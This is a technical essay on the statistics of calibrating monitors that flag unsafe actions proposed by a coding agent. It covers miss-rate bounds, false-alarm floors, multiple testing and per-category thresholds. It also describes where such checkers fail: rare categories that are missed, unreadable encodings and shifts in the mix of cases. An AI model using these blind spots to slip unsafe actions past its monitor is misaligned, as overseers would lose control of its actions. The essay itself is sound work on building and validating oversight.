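If a checker at a fixed threshold catches all n unsafe cases in a fresh test, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1 − δ^(1/n) on its miss rate. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. The rule errs on the cautious side, giving 10% for 30 cases, where the exact limit is 9.5%, and 30% for ten cases, where the exact limit is 25.9%.

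*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small drug trials. Up to 31% of patients on initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin can suffer irreversible hearing loss. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because 31% is a lenient target. Carter and Woolson also repeat an older warning that zero false negatives in a small diagnostic study can create unreasonable optimism. A checker that catches 20 jailbreaks out of 20 could still have a miss rate of 13.9%.

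### Warnings for drivers and robots

The driver-warning study by Luo and colleagues tested calibration sets not much larger than the minimum sizes. The program Trajectron++ predicts the paths of other road users. The warning system uses the predicted distance to the nearest one as its score, counting those ahead of the car as closer than those beside it, and alerts the driver if that distance is too short. A case counts as unsafe if the true distance is below a set limit.

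The data came from two datasets of recorded driving scenes, nuScenes and Lyft. Because trajectories within a scene are correlated, the researchers drew only one trajectory from each scene. They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits, with 50 to 70 unsafe calibration cases for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. Average miss rates stayed within the guaranteed limit, and false alarm rates on nuScenes were generally well below 1%.

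The algorithm rounds the number of permitted ranks up, so it guarantees a limit of ε + 1/(n₁ + 1) rather than the nominal target ε. With ε = 5% and 50 unsafe cases, the limit is 7.0%. Rounding down, as split conformal prediction does, removes the extra term.

Luo and colleagues also describe the variance of the miss rate between splits as very low. On the Lyft data, it ranged from 0.00096 to 0.0024 for targets of 2% to 10%, or standard deviations of 3 to 5 percentage points. At the 4% target, the standard deviation was 4.4 points, more than the target. Some of this spread comes from the limited number of unsafe test cases. The overall spread is roughly what independent failures would produce, which supports their claim that failures were not strongly correlated. But a company that calibrated once on 50 cases could easily get twice the miss rate it wanted.

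In their second study, a neural network estimated the probability that a robot arm's grasp would succeed, and the system warned when the estimate was too low. At ε = 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones; at ε = 10%, these rates were 10% and 4%. Luo and colleagues don't state how many failed grasps they calibrated on, so these results are weak evidence of how the method performs with small samples. When they replaced the network's estimate with random noise, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

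### A floor on false alarms

Could a cleverer rule do better with fewer examples? Luo and colleagues prove a limit for rules that use only the rank of the new score among T unsafe examples. If such a rule guarantees an average miss rate of ε, its false-alarm rate is at least

1 − (1 + T)ε.

A new unsafe action lands in each of the T + 1 possible ranks with probability 1/(T + 1), so a rule with a miss rate of at most ε can pass actions in any given rank with probability at most (T + 1)ε. It therefore can't pass safe actions more often than that.

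With nine examples and a 5% target, the floor is 50%. The rule could reach that floor by tossing a coin for each action, using the lowest-score threshold on heads and flagging the action on tails. With 99 examples and a target of 0.01%, the floor is 99%.

They conjecture that the limit holds for every rule, including rules that use the scores themselves. A slightly weaker version is easy to prove for any distribution-free guarantee with independent cases. Take a safe action that the checker passes with probability p, averaged over calibration sets. Suppose a share 1/(T + 1) of unsafe actions looked exactly like it. More than a third of calibration sets would contain none of these lookalikes, and the checker would then treat the action just as before. Its miss rate would be at least p / (2.72(T + 1)), so a guarantee of ε requires p ≤ 2.72(T + 1)ε. With 99 unsafe examples and a target miss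 rate of 0.01%, the checker must flag at least 97% of safe actions. Flagging fewer at the same target requires either more unsafe examples or an assumption about the unsafe actions that nobody has seen.

### The price of confidence

Luo and colleagues contrast their method, which needs on the order of 1/ε unsafe examples, with conventional confidence guarantees, which they say need on the order of 1/ε². They derive the second figure from Hoeffding's inequality. Even if the checker misses nothing in calibration, that inequality requires

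n₁ ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

At δ = 5%, this requires 600 cases for a 5% target, 14,979 for 1% and about 1.5 million for 0.1%. The exact binomial calculation requires only 59, 299 and 2,995, because (1 − ε)^n₁ ≤ δ holds once n₁ reaches about ln(1/δ)/ε. The minimum for a confidence guarantee is therefore about three times the minimum for an average guarantee at each target.

They call the Hoeffding bound the tightest possible up to constants. That is right for error rates near 50%, where observed rates vary most from sample to sample, but not for rates near zero. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, had already argued that researchers should report classification results with the better calculation, the exact bound.

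The confidence rule still causes more false alarms than the average rule. With 59 unsafe cases and a 5% target, the confidence rule sets the threshold at the lowest score, which gives an average miss rate of 1.7%, while the average rule can use the third-lowest.

### Fitting and calibrating on the same examples

All these counts assume that the checker already exists. A team with only 25 unsafe examples and no checker has to use some of them to train one. If it trains on 15 and calibrates on ten, the lowest average miss rate it can certify is 1/11, or 9.1%. Using all 25 for calibration would lower that to 1/26, or 3.8%.

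Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use all the examples for both purposes. A person watches simulated robot runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe, and the software records the state in which it stopped. The warning system is then a nearest-neighbour classifier, which judges a new state by its distance from the closest recorded unsafe state:

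1. For each of the N unsafe states, measure the distance to the nearest other unsafe state.
2. Sort these N distances and let r be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − ε)(N + 1) rounded up.
3. Warn whenever a new state lies within distance r of any recorded unsafe state.

With N = 25 and ε = 20%, r is the 21st-smallest distance.

The reuse is valid because the unsafe states are treated symmetrically. If we add a new unsafe state to the N old ones and measure each state's distance to its nearest neighbour among the other N, the new state's distance is equally likely to take any rank. A threshold calculated from these distances would satisfy the guarantee, but we would have to recalculate it for every new state. Step 1 avoids this by leaving the new state out. The old states' nearest-neighbour distances then stay the same or increase, and so does r, which may add warnings but cannot add misses.

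Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state. The guarantee still holds because the safe states only change how the method measures distance, and the unsafe states remain interchangeable.

The nearest-neighbour method was tested on a simulated quadcopter whose controller did not know about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of demonstration flights. Each of 20 repetitions used 25 unsafe flights, with 500 flights for testing. The share of flights that crashed without a warning stayed within the bound, which is ε times the crash rate. For comparison, standard classifiers were trained on 15 of the unsafe flights and calibrated on the other ten. The nearest-neighbour method beat all of these except a class-balanced random forest, which performed about as well.

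In another experiment, a camera-guided quadcopter had to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 of them as unsafe. The system used 30 of these unsafe flights, and its average miss rate stayed below ε for every way of summarising the images that the researchers tried. However, each split left only 15 unsafe flights for testing, and all 20 splits reused the same 45.

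Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, required an alert 0.25 seconds before a simulated aircraft exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration, because a warning at the moment of failure is of little use to a pilot. They fitted a linear model on safe flights only, used it to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, and applied the nearest-neighbour method to the prediction. They built the monitor from ten datasets, each with 50 unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 flights.

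The miss rate with the nearest-neighbour score stayed below ε. With a simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, it slightly exceeded ε, which the paper attributes to averaging over only a few datasets. The simpler score also raised fewer false alarms, because it used the definition of "unsafe" directly. The nearest-neighbour score is more useful when nobody can write that definition down.

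A developer could apply the method to text by measuring distances between numerical representations of actions, as long as she doesn't train the representation on the unsafe examples. Near-copies among those examples would be particularly damaging. If she included ten paraphrases of each attack, every example's nearest neighbour would be another paraphrase of the same attack. The radius r would then be tiny, and the checker could miss almost every new attack.

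### Extrapolating beyond the lowest score

Hydrologists estimate floods larger than any on record by fitting a curve to the largest observed values and extending it. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) applies the same idea to prediction intervals when α is below 1/(n + 1). In that range, the ordinary conformal method returns an infinite interval, which is the counterpart of flagging everything.

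For a checker, the dangerous tail consists of unsafe actions with low scores, so let S be the checker's score with its sign reversed. Above a high cut-off u, the method approximates the tail by a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) · (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The developer estimates the scale σ and the shape ξ from the scores beyond u. She then solves for the y that only a share α of unsafe actions would exceed, and sets her threshold at −y.

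The cut-off depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. With 1,000 unsafe cases, a fit to the 50 most extreme and a target miss rate of 0.01%, the cut-off lies 6.2σ beyond u if ξ is close to zero, but 12.3σ beyond u if ξ is 0.2. Fifty scores are hardly enough to tell these two shapes apart.

Pasche and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the cut-off. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and targets from 0.1% to 0.001%, the fitted estimate alone often fell short of the target coverage. Their most cautious version met the target in every setting when the underlying predictions were ideal, and fell slightly short in one setting with a realistic model. With 1,000 cases and the strictest target, it had numerical problems in 85% of repetitions.

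They then forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, calibrating on ten years of daily data and testing on the next 38 years. Their intervals met every target for which the method differs from the ordinary one. At the strictest target, 0.01%, the flow should have exceeded the forecast limit on about 1.4 days of the test period. A method with twice that error rate would still have had at most one exceedance about 23% of the time (treating days as independent), so the test can't confirm that the method meets the strictest target.

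Extrapolation adds the assumption that the unseen tail continues the shape of the visible one. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the coverage as asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit of large samples, and only under certain assumptions. The assumption about the tail's shape is more plausible for river levels than for attacks. If one unsafe action in 2,000 uses an encoding that the checker can't read, those actions may form a separate cluster near a score of zero, which couldn't be detected from the other scores.

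A prior distribution is another way to bring in outside knowledge. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) recommend using one when an event has not yet occurred. Suppose a fixed threshold misses none of 99 fresh unsafe cases, which gives an upper limit of 3.0% on the miss rate. A Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean miss rate of 1%, lowers the limit to 1.5%. This prior has exactly the same effect as adding 99 unsafe cases that were never collected and counting them all as caught.

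### Steering the sample towards rare failures

Raising the share of unsafe cases is harmless, which Luo and colleagues confirmed by deleting safe examples. But favouring some unsafe cases over others changes the population, so the developer has to weight each case by its natural probability divided by its probability under the steered sampling.

Suppose an evaluator believes that all misses occur among encoded commands, which make up 1% of unsafe actions. To bound the overall miss rate at 0.1%, she only has to show that the checker misses at most 10% of encoded commands. At 95% confidence, that takes 29 encoded commands with no misses, compared with 2,995 cases with no misses if she samples from all unsafe actions.

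Nearly all of this saving comes from her belief about the other 99% of unsafe actions. If she had to show that they add at most 0.05 percentage points to the miss rate, she would need about 5,900 examples of them as well. The 1% figure also has to be right. If encoded commands are really 2% of unsafe actions, the bound doubles. In a flight simulator, the engineers choose the distribution of aircraft parameters, so they can calculate the weights exactly for the simulated population, but nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for the actions a coding agent will propose.

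### Pooling similar harms

A team with 33 destructive commands, 33 leaked credentials and 33 disabled tests can pool them into a set of 99 unsafe examples. The bound then applies only to an equal mix of the three, so one kind of harm could have an average miss rate of 15% while the overall average stayed at 5%. Pooling therefore adds the assumption that the proportions will stay roughly the same, or that the checker handles the different harms about equally well.

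To decide whether to pool data from two people who may disagree about what is unsafe, Feldman and colleagues suggest calibrating a system on each person's examples separately and checking whether each system catches the expected share of the other person's examples. If both do, the data can be pooled. With 33 examples per group, this check would detect only large differences.

The experiments also varied how often the quadcopter started on each side of a room, which changed the obstacles it hit. With ε = 5%, the miss rate stayed near 5% under every mix of starting positions, as long as the calibration data included crashes from both sides. When the data included no crashes from one side, the miss rate rose significantly as crashes on that side became more common.

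The theoretical bound is fairly tight in that case but very loose when the calibration data include crashes from both sides. If the two sides' shares of crashes shift from equal to 25% and 75%, it allows a miss rate of up to 47%. A simpler argument lowers that limit to 7.5%. No kind of crash became more than 1.5 times as common, so the average miss rate can't have grown by more than that factor.

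### One miss in a million

Showing with 95% confidence that a checker misses at most one unsafe action in a million takes about three million independent unsafe examples, all of which the checker must flag. Labelling them at one a minute would take one reviewer roughly 25 years of full-time work. If reviewers also have to find the examples by labelling random actions, 1% of which are unsafe, the work would take about 2,500 years. With her 99 examples, the developer could guarantee even an average miss rate of one in a million only by flagging at least 99.97% of safe actions.

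The labels and the sampling would also have to be almost perfect. If one safe action with a near-zero score were mislabelled as unsafe, the threshold would drop to that score. If one in 100,000 unsafe actions is of a kind that the calibration source never produces, the bound on the average miss rate rises from one in a million to 11 in a million.

A claim about one missed harm per million *proposed* actions is much weaker. If one proposed action in 10,000 is unsafe, a 1% miss rate is enough, and 299 unsafe examples can support that with 95% confidence. But finding 299 among randomly chosen actions again takes about three million labels. A red team could supply them sooner, but its actions would have to resemble the agent's own. The developer would still need separate evidence that unsafe actions are this rare.

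## Controlling misses and false alarms together

A checker can always meet a limit on misses by flagging more, so the limit does not control false alarms. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) applied conformal risk control to models that outline gut polyps in colonoscopy images, using the share of polyp pixels missed as the loss. With a 1% target, the models met the limit but wrongly marked as much as 80% of healthy pixels.

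Customers would switch off a coding-agent checker like that, so the developer adds a limit on the false-alarm rate. The miss limit sets the highest usable threshold, and the false-alarm limit sets the lowest. If the lowest is above the highest, no threshold meets both limits. In the nine-action table of the first section, for example, no threshold brings both error rates to zero. More calibration data can't resolve such a conflict, because the checker's scores cause it.

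### Learn then Test

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests, which can cover any number of limits:

1. Train the checker, then list the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, state the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above the limit.
3. Calculate a p-value for each null hypothesis from the calibration data.
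4. Approve the candidates with small enough p-values, after correcting for the number of tests.

For plain misses, the p-value is the binomial probability used in the confidence rule. If a candidate misses x of the n₁ unsafe cases, its p-value is P(Bin(n₁, α) ≤ x), the probability that a checker with a true miss rate of exactly α would miss x or fewer. A p-value is valid if, for any candidate that breaks the limit and any u between 0 and 1, the p-value is at most u with probability at most u.

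Learn then Test limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of approving even one bad candidate, to δ. Approving every candidate with a p-value of 5% or less would be too lenient, because each extra test adds another chance of a mistake. There are several ways to limit the family-wise error rate.

The Bonferroni correction approves a candidate only if its p-value is at most δ/m, where m is the number of candidates. The m chances of a mistake then add up to at most δ, so the chance of making any mistake is at most δ, however the tests depend on one another. But neighbouring thresholds make nearly the same errors on the same cases, so the sum overstates the risk and makes the correction stricter than necessary.

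Fixed-sequence testing orders the candidates beforehand and tests each at the full δ, stopping at the first failure. A mistake can only happen if the first bad candidate in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. However, one poor candidate near the front can end the testing before it reaches any good ones. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) stress in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* that the developer can't fix this by ordering the candidates with the calibration data used to compute the p-values. She can instead start from several places in the order if she divides δ among them.

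Graphical testing gives each candidate a share of δ as its budget. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most its budget, and its budget then goes to other candidates in proportions the developer fixed beforehand. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first candidate starts with the whole budget, and the budget moves to the next candidate after each pass.

Whichever correction the developer uses, she may choose any approved candidate for any reason, even after comparing them all on the same calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by showing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the approved list contains no bad candidates, so no method of choosing from it can pick one. Controlling the false discovery rate, a looser criterion, wouldn't support a free choice, because it limits only the expected share of bad candidates on the list, and she might choose one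 of them.

### One p-value for two limits

With two limits, the null hypothesis is that the candidate exceeds at least one of them. Each candidate has one p-value for misses and one for false alarms, and its overall p-value is the larger of the two.

To see why using the larger p-value is valid, suppose the candidate misses too many unsafe actions. Its overall p-value can be u or lower only if its miss p-value is also u or lower, which has probability at most u. The same argument works if it raises too many false alarms. The developer therefore doesn't have to divide δ by two when she tests a single candidate. If she used the smaller p-value, she could wrongly accept a threshold that flags everything, because its p-value for misses is tiny.

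Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with two thresholds. One threshold rejects pictures that look unlike the training data, and the other determines how many labels to output for the rest. They limited wrongful rejections to 5% and label sets without the true label to 1%, with δ = 10%, and searched about a million pairs of thresholds using 8,000 calibration pictures. A Bonferroni correction would have required p-values below about one in ten million. Graphical testing broke the limits in 10% of the random splits, exactly the rate δ allows. The classifier remained useful under these limits, since the chosen settings also rejected more than 99% of pictures from a different dataset.

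### A worked example

Suppose the developer now has 300 unsafe and 500 safe actions. She wants at most 5% misses and at most 10% false alarms, with δ = 5% for the two claims together.

If she had fixed a single threshold in advance, it could pass with up to 8 misses and 38 false alarms. Eight misses give a p-value of P(Bin(300, 0.05) ≤ 8) = 3.4%, while nine give 6.5%. Similarly, 38 false alarms give P(Bin(500, 0.10) ≤ 38) = 3.9%, while 39 give 5.5%. The observed miss rate can therefore be at most 2.7% and the observed false-alarm rate at most 7.6%.

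In fact, she has 20 candidate thresholds, from 0.02 to 0.40 in steps of 0.02. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.25%, which allows only 5 misses and 31 false alarms.

A single fixed sequence in numerical order would approve nothing. The lowest threshold flags nearly every action, so it fails on false alarms and the testing stops at once. Starting from the highest threshold fails in the same way on misses. She can use two sequences instead, and give each one half of δ:

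- For misses, start at the lowest threshold and move up until a miss p-value exceeds 2.5%.
- For false alarms, start at the highest threshold and move down until a false-alarm p-value exceeds 2.5%.

She approves the thresholds that pass in both sequences. Each sequence has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a threshold that breaks its error limit, so the chance that she approves any such threshold is at most 5%. She doesn't need data to choose the testing order for either sequence, because raising the threshold can only increase misses and reduce false alarms.

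The table compares these methods. Its last column gives the chance that each method approves a threshold whose true rates, 2% misses and 6% false alarms, are well within the limits. This calculation assumes independent cases.

| Method | Highest p-value allowed | Misses allowed | False alarms allowed | Chance of approving the good threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | 5% | 8 | 38 | 80% |
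| Two sequences, any number of thresholds | 2.5% | 7 | 36 | 66% |
| Bonferroni, 20 thresholds | 0.25% | 5 | 31 | 28% |
| Bonferroni, 1,000 thresholds | 0.005% | 2 | 25 | 1% |

Now suppose the calibration data give the following counts around the useful range.

| Threshold | Misses of 300 | False alarms of 500 | Larger p-value | Two sequences | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 44 | 20.8% | reject | reject |
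| 0.12 | 6 | 36 | 1.9% | approve | reject |
| 0.14 | 7 | 30 | 1.6% | approve | reject |
| 0.16 | 8 | 25 | 3.4% | reject | reject |
| 0.18 | 11 | 21 | 17.8% | reject | reject |

No threshold passes with Bonferroni, while 0.12 and 0.14 pass with the two sequences. The developer can choose 0.12 for fewer misses or 0.14 for fewer false alarms. She can also use any value in between, even though it was not on her list. For example, a threshold of 0.13 produces no more misses than 0.14 and no more false alarms than 0.12.

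Graphical testing could have approved more thresholds if she had guessed well beforehand. Suppose an earlier version of the checker had suggested 0.14. She gives that threshold the whole 5% error budget and plans that, if it passes, half the budget will move to each neighbour, 0.12 and 0.16. If either of those passes, its budget will move to the other. The threshold 0.14 passes with a p-value of 1.6%. Next, 0.12 passes with a p-value of 1.9% against a budget of 2.5%. Its budget moves to 0.16, which then has 5% and passes with a p-value of 3.4%. If she had given the whole budget to 0.18 instead, nothing would have passed.

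She has only one threshold to set, so she doesn't need a list of candidates. She can set it at the eighth-lowest unsafe score, which leaves seven misses, and then count the false alarms among the 500 safe actions. She didn't use those actions to choose the threshold, so the binomial test applies to them directly, and the threshold passes if there are 36 or fewer false alarms. The full Learn then Test procedure is more useful for checkers with several thresholds and for error rates that can either rise or fall as a threshold increases.

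### Stacked checkers and Pareto testing

Suppose a fast classifier scores every action and sends those at or above t₁ to a slower language model, which blocks those it scores at or above t₂. With 20 values for each threshold there are 400 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction would allow only 2 misses and 26 false alarms. There is also no obvious order for testing the pairs in sequence, because lowering t₁ reduces misses and raising t₂ increases them, so doing both could change the miss rate in either direction.

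Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use one part of the calibration data to find an order and the other part to test it:

1. Split the calibration set in two.
2. On the first part, measure the error rates and running cost of each setting. Discard every setting that some other setting beats on all of these measures. The settings that remain form the Pareto frontier.
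3. Still on the first part, calculate the larger p-value for each remaining setting and put the lowest first.
4. On the second part, test the settings in this order at the full δ, and stop at the first failure.
5. Among the approved settings, choose the best on whatever has no limit, such as the number of calls to the slower model.

The order depends only on the first part, so fixed-sequence testing remains valid on the second.

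Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used the method to speed up BERT, a language model, on text classification tasks. Three thresholds controlled how much computation the model skipped by dropping words, removing some of its internal components or stopping at an early layer. The thresholds gave 6,480 possible settings. They limited the loss of accuracy, with δ = 10%, and looked for the approved setting that needed the least computation. The comparison method, from *Learn then Test*, also splits the data but orders the settings by p-value alone, without first discarding the inferior ones. The table shows the factor by which the selected settings reduced computation, relative to the full model, when accuracy could fall by at most 2.5 percentage points.

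| Task | Ordering by p-value alone | Pareto testing |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in film reviews (IMDB) | 1.69 | 4.82 |
| Topics of news articles (AG News) | 2.11 | 2.42 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 1.35 | 1.37 |

The gain is large on the film reviews and small on the other tasks. On the film reviews it shrinks when the limit is looser, to 4.82 against 4.18 at a 10-point loss. These figures are averages over only ten random splits. A version of graphical testing did slightly better than Pareto testing on the last two tasks, at 1.89 and 1.38. When the researchers instead limited the cost and minimised the loss of accuracy, most of the methods performed about equally well.

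Splitting the data in half also leaves the developer with only 150 unsafe and 250 safe actions to test on, so a threshold can pass with at most 2 misses and 16 false alarms. Even if the good threshold from the earlier comparison came first in the order, it would pass only 28% of the time, the same as with Bonferroni over 20 thresholds. The experiments in the table had calibration sets of 3,400 to 5,000 cases. Pareto testing therefore suits a checker with several thresholds and plenty of data, while the two sequences are better for a single threshold.

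### Error rates that move both ways

Learn then Test tests each candidate threshold separately, so the error rate doesn't have to move in one direction as the threshold changes. It can therefore limit the unsafe share of the actions that a checker passes, which both rises and falls. The developer calculates each threshold's p-value from only the cases that pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this for an image classifier that may decline to answer, and they leave out thresholds at which it answers fewer than 25 times. When the error rate can both rise and fall, the developer has no guaranteed order for testing thresholds, so she needs a Bonferroni correction or an order chosen from earlier data.

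Conformal risk control can also work without this condition, but it needs an extra allowance. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that with n independent cases, m candidate thresholds and a maximum loss of 1, the average loss exceeds the target by at most

√(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

This allowance is of order √(log m / n), so the number of cases, n, affects it much more than the number of thresholds, m. With 100 thresholds, the allowance is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.8 for 10,000. Doubling the number of thresholds to 200 raises the allowance for 10,000 cases only to 1.9 points. The theorem also assumes that the last threshold on the list, which serves as the fallback, has a true average loss within the target.

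The developer subtracts the allowance from the target before she calibrates, which keeps the average loss within the original target. With 20 thresholds and 300 cases, the allowance is 8.9 percentage points, so she can't use this method for a 5% target. Aldirawi and colleagues show that for some distributions this selection rule exceeds its target by an amount of the same order as the allowance, so a better proof wouldn't remove the problem.

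A different rule can still do better. Suppose the loss is 0 or 1, and the developer runs Learn then Test with a limit of 4% and δ = 1%. The limit fails for at most 1% of calibration sets, and the loss is at most 1 in those cases, so the average loss is at most 4% + 1% = 5%, provided that her fallback setting also stays within 4%. With 300 cases and 20 thresholds, a threshold passes the Bonferroni correction if it makes two errors or fewer. This is strict, but a good checker could meet it. This rule does better because it uses the exact binomial calculation, while the allowance rests on the looser Hoeffding inequality.

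### When no candidate passes

An empty approved list means the data didn't support any candidate at the chosen confidence. Some candidates may still meet every limit, so the developer should look at the observed rates to find the likely cause.

Suppose her best threshold has 12 misses in 300 and 45 false alarms in 500. The observed rates of 4% and 9% are within both limits, but the p-values are about 26% and 25%. If these are the true rates, she would need roughly 1,300 unsafe and 2,400 safe actions for each test to have an even chance of passing. This assumes she fixes one threshold in advance.

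Sometimes the limit is too strict for the sample size. Anthropic's full pipeline raised false alarms on 0.4% of real tool calls, so the developer might want a limit of 0.5%. Her 500 safe actions are too few to support that limit at 95% confidence, which requires at least 598 even if none of them raises a false alarm. Safe actions are easy to collect, so she can readily enlarge the sample.

If every candidate that keeps false alarms acceptable misses, say, 8% of a large sample of unsafe cases, the checker isn't good enough to meet both limits. The options are then to improve it, accept a looser limit or have people review more of its decisions. Any looser limit or new candidate chosen after seeing these results needs fresh calibration data.

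She should also decide in advance what the software will do if no threshold passes both tests. For a coding agent, the obvious fallback is to ask the user to approve every action. With the two-sequence method, a less drastic fallback is to use the highest threshold that passed the test for misses and give up the false-alarm limit. The miss guarantee still holds, so she can have 97.5% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%.

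### Training the checker to meet the limit

Yeh and colleagues reduced the false positives of their polyp model by building the miss limit into training. Ordinary training doesn't take the eventual threshold into account, so the model may put effort into distinctions that make no difference at that threshold. Their method, conformal risk training, fine-tunes the model on small batches of images and does the following with each batch:

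1. Split the batch in two, and use conformal risk control on one half to find the threshold that meets the miss target.
2. Measure the false positives on the other half at that threshold, using a smoothed count that changes gradually with the scores.
3. Adjust the model to reduce this count, allowing for the fact that any change to the model also moves the threshold.

The last step would normally be difficult, because a threshold isn't a smooth function of the model. But if no scores tie, the threshold equals the score of one particular polyp pixel, so the training program can use the change in that pixel's score to calculate the change in the threshold.

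The experiments compared conformal risk training with the original model and with ordinary fine-tuning, using images from four public collections, ten random splits and miss targets of 1%, 5% and 10%. All three models kept their average miss rate within the target. Conformal risk training cut the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target. This is a substantial gain but may not be enough, since a 42% cut to a false-positive rate of 80% still leaves about 46%. The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on false positives, so a developer who needs one still has to test whether the model meets it.

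Training uses up unsafe examples as well. The thresholds found during training come with no guarantee for the finished model, so Yeh and colleagues calibrate again on fresh data. For plain misses at a 5% target, each calibration half-batch would need at least 19 unsafe actions to give the model a useful signal. If the developer used 200 of her 300 unsafe actions for training, the final threshold could miss only one of the remaining 100 at 95% confidence.

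## Holding the miss rate within each harm category or user group

The overall miss rate is an average over all unsafe actions, so a checker can keep it within the bound while missing half of the unsafe actions in a small category. Suppose the coding agent's unsafe actions come through three tools.

| Type of action | Share of unsafe actions | Miss rate | Misses per 10,000 unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
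| Shell commands | 80% | 2% | 160 |
| Uploads | 15% | 5% | 75 |
| Changes to test settings | 5% | 50% | 250 |
| All | 100% | 4.85% | 485 |

The checker meets the developer's 5% target, but more than half of its misses are changes to test settings. Her 99 calibration actions would include about five such changes, and two or three misses among them would be easy to overlook.

A group with a share g of unsafe actions can have a miss rate of up to α/g without breaking an overall bound of α. If g and α are both 5%, the classifier can miss every unsafe action in that group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25.

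The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of unsafe actions. If changes to test settings grew to 20% of unsafe actions and the other two types shrank in proportion, the overall rate would rise to 12% with no change to the checker.

### A separate threshold for each group

The direct remedy is to calibrate each group on its own:

1. Fix the groups before looking at the calibration data.
2. Sort the unsafe calibration actions into the groups and apply the usual rank rule within each.
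3. For each new action, look up its group and use that group's threshold.

Statisticians call this method Mondrian conformal prediction. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, credit it to Vovk and colleagues in 2003. It is valid for the same reason as calibrating on the unsafe cases alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the argument holds for any fixed subset of cases, including one defined by both the input and the label, such as "unsafe uploads". The miss rate in each group is then at most α on average, and changes in the mix of groups can't push the overall rate above α.

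Separate thresholds may redistribute misses without reducing the total. If every group in the table had a 5% miss rate, 10,000 unsafe actions would produce 400 + 75 + 25 = 500 misses, slightly more than before. Shell commands would have fewer false alarms but more misses. To avoid this, the developer can give each group the lower of its own threshold and the old overall one, which would leave 160 + 75 + 25 = 260 misses.

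A 5% average target for the miss rate requires at least 19 unsafe cases in each group, which is a problem for small groups. The developer's 99 actions split into groups of about 79, 15 and 5, so she would have to flag every action in the two smaller groups, uploads and changes to test settings, until she had collected more cases. Flagging every change to test settings may be tolerable if the agent seldom makes one.

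### What five groups require

Suppose she has five groups and wants to limit the miss rate to 5% in each. She can use a separate threshold for each group, or apply the lowest of the five to every action. The shared threshold is valid for every group because lowering a group's threshold cannot increase its misses. The table gives the minimum numbers of unsafe cases.

| Promise | Thresholds | Cases per group | Total |
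|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on average in each group | separate or shared | 19 | 95 |
| 95% confidence for each group taken alone | separate | 59 | 295 |
| 95% confidence that all five limits hold | separate | 90 | 450 |
| 95% confidence that all five limits hold | shared | 59 | 295 |

If each group's limit holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the five fails could be as high as 23%. To guarantee all five together with 95% confidence, she divides δ by five and calibrates each group at 99% confidence, which takes 90 cases per group.

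A shared threshold doesn't require this division. Suppose the weakest group is the one that needs the lowest threshold to reach a 5% miss rate. If the shared threshold is too high for any group, it is also too high for the weakest one. We don't know which group that is, but its own calibrated threshold is too high with probability at most 5%, and the shared threshold is never higher than that one. The probability that the shared threshold is too high for any group is therefore also at most 5%. This approach needs fewer examples but causes more false alarms, because every group gets a threshold low enough for the weakest.

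She could also tighten the overall bound and ignore the groups. Barber and colleagues point out that an overall limit of αg keeps the miss rate at or below α in every group with a share of at least g. For five equal groups, that means an overall target of 1%, which takes 99 unsafe cases on average or 299 for 95% confidence. If the smallest group has a 5% share, the target drops to 0.25%, and the numbers rise to 399 and 1,197. She would need to draw about that many at random to find 19 or 59 cases from that group. Seeking out cases from the small groups therefore takes far fewer cases, as long as the ones she finds are typical of their group. However, the stricter overall bound also protects groups of at least that size that nobody has thought of.

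### Overlapping groups and categories known only after labelling

Groups can overlap, since a customer can both write in Spanish and use the free plan. One way to handle this is to calibrate a separate threshold for each combination of features. If the limit holds in each combination, it also holds in any group made up of them. However, five yes-or-no features give 32 combinations, which together need 608 unsafe cases to target an average miss rate of 5%.

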